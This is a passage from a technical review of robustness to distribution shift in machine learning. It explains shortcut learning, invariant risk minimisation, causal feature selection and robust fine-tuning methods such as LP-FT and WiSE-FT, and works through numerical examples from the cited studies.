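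Logistic regression would give the misleading feature a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 and classify 84% of those examples correctly. LDA overweights the feature because it models a two-valued feature as Gaussian. A generative classifier can do worse than a discriminative one when its model of the input is wrong and the reliable feature is too noisy to compensate.

Generative classifiers also need a lot of computation, because they must evaluate every class separately. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) describes an earlier diffusion classifier that used 25 noise samples for every class and then 250 for each of the best five. With 1,000 classes, that takes 26,250 runs of the network for one image, whereas an ordinary classifier needs one.

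Chen and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using an autoregressive image model that predicts an image from coarse to fine. It computes a class's probability in one run, and the coarse stages, which contain 55 of the 680 tokens, are enough to eliminate most classes. On 100 ImageNet classes, the improved classifier came within one percentage point of a diffusion classifier's accuracy with 89 times less computation.

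The diffusion classifier had an advantage on sketches, but it had no noticeable advantage on most shifted versions of ImageNet and was less robust than earlier studies had reported for diffusion classifiers. Chen and colleagues suspect that the gain on sketches comes from training on noisy images. If so, the generative objective is not responsible for that gain. The results on CivilComments can still hold, because the model used there never learned to remove noise and the test involved a bias in the training data, not a new style of image.

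### Matching human similarity judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, used human judgements to reorganise existing backbones. An ordinary Vision Transformer, for example, placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. The method, called AligNet, has three steps:

1. People saw three objects at a time and chose the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues took representations x from SigLIP, a caption-trained model, and learned a transformation Wx + b whose similarities reproduced the choices, including how uncertain people were.
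2. They used this teacher to group ImageNet's pictures into clusters. They then formed triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and computed the teacher's similarities for each pair.
3. They fine-tuned a student backbone to reproduce those similarities, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

The softmax function turns the three similarities into probabilities. If a dog and a wolf have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of 0 to a chair, the dog and wolf form the closest pair with probability e² / (e² + 2), or 0.79. The student's loss measures how far its probabilities differ from the teacher's. Using the teacher's probabilities as targets lets a fairly small set of human judgements guide training on any number of ImageNet triplets.

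Fine-tuning improved every student on all four BREEDS tests, in which the subgroups within a class, such as breeds of dog, differ between training and testing. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points. With only one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of backbone and dataset. The students included captioning models, ordinary classifiers and self-supervised backbones, so the method doesn't depend on one kind of pretraining.

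These comparisons keep each student's architecture and size fixed, but not what it has learned from. The teacher is a large model trained extensively on captioned images, and the student may have learned other useful features from it along with the human similarity structure. Comparing the student before and after fine-tuning can't separate their effects.

A survey of existing models found a weaker link between similarity to humans and robustness. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. On one measure of agreement, the five models closest to people averaged 59.9% on ImageNet-A. The five furthest from people scored 30.9%, higher than the 10.3% scored by the five with closest to average agreement.

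Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted such a U-shape for learning from few examples. Suppose a learner and a teacher disagree with probability ε about which of two objects is more like a third. Each answer from the teacher then carries 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits of useful information. This amount is zero at ε = 0.5 but about 0.53 at both 0.1 and 0.9, because a learner can reverse answers that are usually wrong.

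Sucholutsky and Griffiths also corrected for accuracy on ImageNet. This left correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 between the squared distance from average agreement with people and accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The largest accounts for only about 6% of the remaining variation. Because the distance is squared, unusually low agreement counts the same as unusually high agreement.

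Training data could explain part of even this link. Some of the models had also been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which tended to increase their agreement with people, and correcting for ImageNet accuracy may not remove the effect of this extra data. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found only a weak overall correlation between robustness to adversarial perturbations and average similarity to human vision across 118 models.

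### Which effects remain with equal data?

Smaller experiments give a fairer comparison between self-supervision and label prediction. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, 2022) compared self-supervised networks and autoencoders with supervised networks on artificial and realistic shifts. The output layer was trained on a small amount of shifted data so that its own reliance on misleading features would not affect the comparison. The representations learned without labels generalised better under a wide variety of shifts. This shows that they contained more useful information for the new data, but a developer without labelled examples from the new setting might not be able to use it.

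Self-supervision also has weaknesses. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) reports that contrastive networks were generally more robust than supervised ones when the data for the later task was corrupted. When the pretraining images were corrupted, contrastive learning was vulnerable to shuffled patches and changes in pixel intensity, probably because it learns only from the images, whereas a supervised network still has the correct labels.

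In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of change, such as snow, at five levels of severity. With equal training data and model size, models pretrained with self-supervision and then fine-tuned were more robust than models trained with supervision. Accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.05 for a masked autoencoder and 0.07 for a supervised Vision Transformer. It fell by 0.106 for a diffusion classifier. However, the test images are synthetic, and Dünkel and colleagues removed failed ones with a filter based partly on CLIP and DINOv2 features. This filter might favour networks similar to CLIP and DINOv2.

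The choice between two self-supervised losses may matter less. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) compares the usual contrastive loss with a new one based on how well the network ranks matching images. In each comparison, the model with higher ordinary accuracy also did at least as well on average under shift.

With equal data, self-supervised pretraining seems to have a modest advantage over label prediction. Self-supervised models can differ from each other by much more. DINOv3 and Web-DINO have about the same number of weights, but their ImageNet-R scores differ by 15.5 points after training on different images with different recipes. The generative objective had a large effect in the matched test on CivilComments, where the training data contained a strong bias, but it also reduced ordinary accuracy by 11.6 points.

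## Can representations be made to ignore misleading features?

A generative objective can make a classifier rely less on misleading features, but other researchers have tried more direct ways to stop networks from using them. Some look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across several sources of data. Others give each property of a scene its own part of the representation, and still others use only features that cause the outcome. All these approaches depend on information that an ordinary labelled dataset does not contain.

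### Why networks take shortcuts

Researchers call reliance on spurious features shortcut learning. One explanation is that spurious features add useful information when the stable ones are noisy. Another common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on features that are easier to learn. For example, a network trained to recognize cows may rely on green grass because it is much easier to detect than a cow's outline.

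*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed that neither explanation is necessary. It studied linear classifiers on tasks where a simple stable feature correctly predicts the label of every training example and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. The classifiers still used the spurious feature because of two properties of the training data.

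One reason is what they call a geometric skew. Suppose a classifier separates cows from camels with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a positive score means cow. The shape feature x₁ is positive for cows and negative for camels. The background feature x₂ is 2 for grass and −2 for sand, and most cows in the training data stand on grass. Given enough time, gradient descent tends towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every training cow a score of at least 1 and every training camel a score of at most −1.

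Suppose the least cow-like cow has x₁ = 1 on both backgrounds, and the camels mirror the cows. The weights must then satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 for grass and w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 for sand. The smallest solution is w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gives the background no weight. But cows on sand are rare, so the training data may not include one with x₁ as low as 1. If the least cow-like cow on sand in the data has x₁ = 4, the second condition becomes 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest solution is w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.3. A new cow on sand with x₁ = 1 then gets a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel.

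Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for a spurious feature with values of +1 and −1:

1 − 2√(m/a) ≤ w_s ≤ a/m − 1

Here w_s is the weight of the spurious feature. The number a is the size of the smallest weights that fit all the training data using only stable features, and m is the size needed to fit just the examples where the spurious feature is wrong. If m/a is 0.04, w_s is at least 0.6. Reversing the feature then lowers a score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose score was 1. If m equals a, the upper bound on w_s is 0, so the classifier gives the spurious feature no positive weight.

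The other reason is a statistical skew, which comes from how often each animal appears with each background. Early in training, all examples have about the same loss and pull equally on the weights. If 90% of cows are on grass and 90% of camels on sand, the average pull on the background weight is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times the size of the background feature. Later steps can undo this, but only slowly, because the gradients shrink as the loss falls. The background's share of the score decreases in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the share it has at step 1,000 can take until step 1,000,000.

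To test this effect alone, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a feature that conflicted with it. They then duplicated the matching images to outnumber the others by ten to one. Duplicates do not change which examples are hardest, so they create no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data, including a ResNet on CIFAR-10, relied more on the spurious feature. The proofs cover only linear classifiers on easy tasks, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes in more complicated tasks.

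### Texture bias and the role of architecture

The best-known claim about shortcuts in image models is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. It comes from a 2019 experiment in which Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. The networks tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape.

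Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the combined images, texture covered the background as well as the object, so networks received more evidence for the texture's class. The textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

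Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each model kept. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, did the same with a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape, and smoothed away fine detail to suppress texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy with overall shape disrupted and 80% with texture suppressed, but only 28% with local shape disrupted. Twenty human participants kept 76% of their accuracy with local shape disrupted.

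These results show that the network depends heavily on local shape, but they are weaker evidence that it depends little on texture. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture information, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape information. Stronger smoothing might have reduced accuracy more.

The training recipe changed reliance on local shape more than the architecture did. With a modern recipe, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 65% for ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network. Some other designs, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended strongly on local shape, but Burgert and colleagues used released versions trained with different recipes, so architecture may not explain the difference. Architecture can matter when the recipe is fixed. Wang and colleagues gave a convolutional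 network larger patches, and its accuracy on images with misleading textures rose.

Activation functions affect simplicity bias too. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined untrained networks with random weights. Networks with ReLU tended to compute simple functions, but other activation functions could bias networks toward more complex ones. In later work, Teney and colleagues learned new activation functions for particular tasks. These did better than ReLU in some cases of shortcut learning, but on image tasks the best ones were almost the same as ReLU and GELU. Changing the activation function therefore seems unlikely to remove shortcuts from image models in general.

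### Looking for stable features

A misleading feature may give itself away if its relation to the label varies between data sources, such as hospitals or time periods. Researchers call these sources environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a representation Φ that allows one output layer w to be optimal in every training environment at once:

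minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w also minimises R_e(w∘Φ) for each environment e

R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying the output layer to the representation. This problem is too hard to solve directly, so developers use an approximation called IRMv1. It lets Φ compute the final score, multiplies the score by a number w fixed at 1, and penalises the model if changing w would reduce the loss in any environment:

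minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Suppose the task is to recognise coloured digits. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in both. Ordinary training on the combined data gives more weight to colour, which is right 85% of the time. But if each feature takes the values +1 and −1, the best weight for colour drops from ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in the first environment to ln 4 ≈ 1.4 in the second, while the best weight for shape is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in both.

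The result depends on λ. A classifier that uses colour with the best weight for the combined data has a total loss of 0.85, and its squared derivatives add up to 0.015. A classifier that uses shape has a total loss of 1.12 and no penalty. With λ = 10, the colour classifier's loss plus penalty is 1.00, which is still lower than the shape classifier's 1.12. With λ = 100, it rises to 2.35, which is higher.

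IRM needs enough environments as well as a suitable λ. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM can fail even in a linear model unless there are more environments than spurious dimensions. Otherwise, a classifier can combine spurious features in a way that looks stable across all the environments. The paper also shows that a non-linear network can nearly satisfy the IRM objective during training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different data.

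Practical tests were also disappointing. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a set of image tests with several environments, and used it to compare methods for generalising to new environments under the same conditions. No method, including IRM, was consistently better than ordinary training on the combined data. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar result for most methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, though its own method improved on ordinary training in almost all cases. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that such results show only that the alternatives had not improved much on ordinary training, not that ordinary training is safe.

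### When invariance helps

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text under conditions that suit it better. They froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only the output layer, so ordinary training and IRM differed only in their objective. They added misleading cues to three datasets, made the cues stronger in one training environment than in the other, and reversed them for the test.

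In all nine experiments, IRM was more accurate than ordinary training when the cues were reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and less accurate on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. In another test, on real biographies where gender had been a clue to a person's profession, average accuracy after the reversal was 78.8% with IRM and 43.4% with ordinary training.

The drawback was clearer when the language model had already learned a meaning for the cue. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews so that, in the training data, Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones.

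| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews, no added name | 0.759 | 0.716 |
| Name agrees with the label | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Name contradicts the label | 0.574 | 0.671 |

IRM made the classifier depend much less on the names but lowered accuracy on reviews without them. With a smaller penalty (λ = 10), average accuracy over the three kinds of review was slightly higher than with ordinary training (0.745 against 0.739), but the classifier still depended on the names. A developer who expects few contradictory cues might reasonably prefer ordinary training.

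These results are compatible with those from DomainBed because Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments to differ in the strength of the cue. They cite earlier work on language in which IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when researchers chose environments that differed in a known bias. Their experiment does not show whether IRM can remove a cue from a representation, because the backbone was frozen and only the output layer could learn to ignore the names.

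### When removal is possible at all

Theoretical work by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, helps explain why the choice of environments matters so much. (This is a different group from the one that studied attention in transformers.) They consider inputs with d dimensions, of which k carry the stable signal, and let γ measure how much the spurious features vary between environments. In one of their models, if the spurious features relate to the label in the same way everywhere, no amount of data can identify the stable ones. With enough variation in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

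k(d − k) / (Eγ²)

where E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, but doubling γ cuts it to a quarter. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. For the general case, their condition also requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 11 if there are ten spurious dimensions, though fewer may be enough when the spurious features have a simpler structure.

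Even when there are enough data to identify the stable features, finding them may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples. They show that an efficient algorithm could solve these problems with the same data only if it could also solve another problem, which they assume is hard. This is a worst-case result, and they do not claim that the assumption follows from better-known ones. In simulations, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

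They also tested IRM on real images against Group DRO, which reduces the loss of whichever known group is doing worst. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for data with and without a strong bias shared by the environments.

| Dataset and bias | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, strong bias | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| CelebA, no shared bias | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
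| Waterbirds, strong bias | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Waterbirds, no shared bias | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Both methods help most when the bias is strong. But ordinary training on the less biased data does better than either method on the more biased data, consistent with the earlier finding that a small de-biased dataset can outperform a large biased one. Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence for the value of diverse environments, but they changed the strength of the bias, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

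### Removing a known feature

Developers sometimes know which feature is misleading and have recorded its value for each training example. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use this record without needing data from several environments. Let y be the label and z the misleading feature, such as the background. The method first gives each example the weight p(y) / p(y|z), which makes y and z independent in the weighted data.

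For example, take 100 cows and 100 penguins, with 90 cows on grass and 10 on snow, and the reverse for penguins. Each cow on grass gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each cow on snow gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 cows on grass now count as 50, and so do the 10 on snow. The weighting only works if every combination of label and background occurs in the data.

Reweighting alone may not be enough, because some features mix the label with z. Suppose the network receives two inputs, x₁ = y − z and x₂ = y + z, each with some added noise. After reweighting, x₁ still predicts y. But if z is usually close to 2y in later data, x₁ will be close to −y and predict the wrong label. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2y plus noise, so it doesn't depend on z.

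Puli and colleagues therefore require that, in the reweighted data, z gives no further information about y once the representation is known. The sum passes this test, but x₁ fails it. They prove that a classifier based on a representation that passes does at least as well as one that ignores the input, no matter how the relation between y and z changes, provided nothing else changes. In chest X-rays, they treated the areas outside the lungs as the misleading feature, and the resulting models could predict pneumonia despite strong spurious correlations. This helps in practice because a developer can often say which part of an image should not matter without knowing what misleading clue it contains.

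### Separating the factors of a scene

A disentangled representation stores features such as an object's shape, its colour and the background in separate parts, so an output layer could use the shape and ignore the rest. Researchers hoped that networks could learn such representations from images alone. They often trained networks to compress and reconstruct images while keeping the parts of the representation statistically independent.

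In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that independence cannot guarantee this. Suppose images vary in size z₁ and colour z₂, which are independent and follow the same standard normal distribution. Now define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes size with colour. A network that stores u₁ and u₂ can reconstruct every image just as well as one that stores z₁ and z₂, so even unlimited images would not be enough to tell which is right. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many transformations mix all the factors but leave their distribution unchanged.

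Disentanglement therefore needs labels for some factors, or correct assumptions about the data or architecture. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starting weights and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

A disentangled representation might still fail on new combinations of familiar properties. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero and colleagues (2021) left some combinations of shape, colour and position out of the training data. Models with more disentangled representations were no better at the harder combinations. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott and colleagues (2021) tested 17 methods, some of which used labels for every factor during training. They trained more than 2,000 models. In one example, they trained models on small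 and medium objects, then tested them on large ones. All the methods struggled, regardless of supervision or architecture, so the lack of labels can't be the only problem.

Object-centred networks divide a scene by object instead of by property. They usually have several vectors, called slots, that compete to represent different parts of the image. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) found that these representations were generally robust to changes in individual objects. Robustness varied much more when changes affected the image in a less structured way.

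Slots may also be unnecessary for this purpose. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein and colleagues used pretrained segmentation models to outline the objects in an image, then encoded each object separately. This worked better than slot-based methods, including on images with misleading backgrounds. The result fits Puli and colleagues' theory, in which a picture of the animal alone is an ideal representation for telling cows from penguins. But a method that separates objects must still determine which one the label describes, and it can't remove a misleading feature that is part of the object.

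### Using only causes

In a table of personal or medical records, each column already has a meaning, so a developer can choose features by hand. Causal theory gives a reason to choose the direct causes of the outcome. If the model has all of them and the process that produces the outcome stays the same, their relation to the outcome will hold no matter how much the other features change.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. For each task, they compared three sets of features. In the diabetes task, for example, the causal set included education and former smoking. A larger "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. The full set also included high blood pressure and heart disease,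 which diabetes can cause.

Models that used all the features were the most accurate on both familiar and new domains in every task, within the margin of error. They also didn't generally lose more accuracy than the others in a new domain. Specialised causal methods, including IRM, did no better than standard models with the arguably causal features. The strictly causal sets were often very small (5 of 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital), and in 7 of the 16 tasks the models that used them did little more than predict the most common outcome. But the small size of these sets can't fully explain the result, because the arguably causal sets were much larger and still had no advantage over the full set.

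Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tests did not meet the theory's conditions. In three of the tasks, many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal changed their relation to the outcome between domains, while many others stayed stable. Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which causal features win. A simplified version is

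y = x + s·r + noise

where x is a cause, r is a non-causal feature, and s is 1 in training. Suppose x and r are independent, and x, r and the noise each have mean 0 and variance 1. A model with both features learns to predict x + r, and its average squared error in a new domain is (1 − s)² + 1. A model with only x has an error of s² + 1. If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2, so the full model wins. If s becomes −1, they are 5 and 2. The causal model does better only once s falls below 0.5, which means that r must lose more than half of its relation to the outcome before it is worth discarding.

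Nastl and Hardt had said that their results cast doubt on the theory's assumptions without contradicting the theory itself. The reply strengthens that practical point because it suggests that even careful experts cannot easily tell which features will be stable.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces the problem to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, whether a household receives food stamps depends partly on state rules that a survey may not record. If a hidden confounder differs between states, the relationship between the recorded causes and the outcome can differ too. In one simulation, the outcome rose with a feature in every environment, but a model trained on the combined data learned a negative relationship. Models trained with IRM and Group DRO had similar errors. Adding a feature that carries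 information about the hidden variable can correct the error, even if that feature doesn't cause the outcome.

Their theory also suggests that invariance can remove too much. For a representation Z, an outcome Y, a prediction Ŷ and an environment E, they derive

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) − I(Z; Y | Ŷ)

when a hidden confounder affects both the features and the outcome, and one of these also affects the other. I(Y; Ŷ) is mutual information, which measures how much the prediction reveals about the outcome. The first term on the right is what the representation reveals about the outcome within each environment, and the second is the part that the prediction fails to use. A representation that drops everything specific to an environment can therefore make predictions worse.

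In *When Shifts Happen*, a conference presentation of this work, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give accuracies in new domains for Nastl and Hardt's three feature sets. The VREx method penalises differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
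| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Adding the arguably causal features raised every method's accuracy, by 1.8 to 6.9 points. Adding the rest changed accuracy by less than 2 points and slightly lowered it for three of the five methods. Much of the causal models' weakness may therefore come from leaving out plausible causes rather than features that clearly aren't causes.

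## How much robustness survives fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can make a robust backbone less accurate on shifted images. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured this loss in a large CLIP model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). As a zero-shot classifier, the model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% on five shifted datasets (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A). After they fine-tuned all its weights on ImageNet, its ImageNet accuracy rose to 86.2%, but its average on the shifted datasets fell to 68.6%.

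### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain such losses with a model of two linear layers. The backbone is a matrix B that turns an input x into features Bx, and the output layer v turns these into a prediction v·Bx. The backbone is pretrained, but the output layer is new, so its weights usually start at random values or zero. For one training example with correct output y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

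2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

Each update therefore changes the features only along the direction of a training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the features Bu never change. But the same output layer applies to every input, so once it adapts to the new features of familiar inputs, it no longer fits unfamiliar inputs, whose features have not changed. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

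For example, suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the backbone computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature is ideal because doubling it always gives the right answer. Suppose also that x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns to multiply it by v = 2, which is correct for every input.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and training ends when v × b₁ = 2. This gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25, while b₂ stays at 1. The prediction for the familiar input (1, 0) is then correct, at 1.60 × 1.25 = 2. The prediction for the new input (0, 1) is 1 × 1.25 = 1.25, but it should be 2.

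Fine-tuning a two-layer network leaves the first-layer weights at their pretrained values in directions the fine-tuning data doesn't span, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' one-layer analysis. This isn't enough to preserve robustness, because fine-tuning also changes the output layer that uses those weights.

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error that fine-tuning leaves on shifted inputs:

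√L ≥ √σ × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

L is the average squared error, and σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. θ is the largest angle between the directions the k features use and those missing from the training data, w contains the correct weights for the whole model, and ε limits the error in the pretrained features. φ measures how far the output layer starts from the correct one. The bound holds throughout training, so it still applies if training stops early. But if φ is 0, the bound no longer implies any error, so starting with a better output layer may help.

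### Training the output layer first

Developers can get a better starting point for fine-tuning all the weights by linear probing first, a sequence known as LP-FT. In the example above, fine-tuning would start at v = 2, where the training error is already zero, so the weights would not change.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten distribution shifts, using pretrained ResNet-50s and a CLIP transformer.

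| Method | Average ordinary accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Most of linear probing's 6.9-point lead over fine-tuning under shift comes from three test sets. It led by 18 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and by 24 points when models trained on sketches were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Its lead on the other seven sets averaged about one point. Fine-tuning did better on ImageNet-V2 and a repeat of CIFAR-10, both of which closely resemble the training data. It also did better under shift on a set of animal pictures (71% against 66%) when the backbone had worse features. The theory predicts both exceptions, since it assumes good features and a large shift.

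Measurements of the features only partly support the explanation. On the animal pictures, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but in the linear model the features of inputs perpendicular to the training data would not move at all. LP-FT moved both sets of features by about 0.001, so it preserved the original features much better.

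A good initial output layer may not prevent all the damage from fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues started with CLIP's zero-shot classifier as the output layer, and fine-tuning still lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by 4.8 points. However, that classifier was far from ideal for ImageNet, since training only a linear output layer raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 85.2%.

### Averaging the old and new weights

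Wortsman and colleagues' own remedy, WiSE-FT, combines the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights, θ₁ the fine-tuned weights, and α a number between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra computation.

| Model | ImageNet | Average on shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Original (α = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Averaged (α = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
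| Fine-tuned (α = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

The two accuracies, plotted against each other as α rises from 0 to 1, form a curve that bends outwards. Choosing between the original and fine-tuned models at random for each image would give 81.4% and 71.0%, which is on the straight line between the two models' results. The averaged model beats both models on both measures. The best α for each measure gave 87.1% and 77.4%, so 0.5 was close to optimal.

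The reason is clearest when only the output layer has changed, because averaging the two models' weights is then the same as averaging their class scores. Suppose the original model gives a sketch of a hound a score of 5 for "hound" and 1 for "mop", while the fine-tuned model gives 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the averaged model correctly predicts "hound". Wortsman and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores was usually larger for the original model on shifted images and for the fine-tuned model on ordinary ones. The averaged prediction therefore tends to follow whichever model is more accurate on that kind of image.

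This explanation doesn't cover averaging all the layers of a deep network. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging their weights usually produces a network that is no better than guessing. Fine-tuning seems to stay in a region around the starting weights where the error remains low along a straight path, but Wortsman and colleagues leave open why accuracy under shift improves so much there.

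Averaging also makes the result less dependent on training settings. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under shift. A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy could choose the one that does worse under shift. WiSE-FT also improved accuracy under shift by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife photographs, even though the original model scored below 30% on both.

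The method needs an original model that can already perform the task, and self-supervised backbones can't do that without an output layer. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) solves this by averaging a linear-probed model with an LP-FT model.

### Retraining only the last layer

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments, neither LP-FT nor starting from a zero-shot output layer solved the problem of biased fine-tuning data. A network trained on such data might fail because it never learned the stable features, or because its output layer gives them too little weight.

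In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where 95% of the training images show a bird against its usual background. The network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The fine-tuned network could therefore recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds often changed its predictions.

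Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, freezes the fine-tuned backbone and trains a new output layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst. In MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are the misleading feature.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
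|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Training a new last layer works about as well as Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. But average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points.

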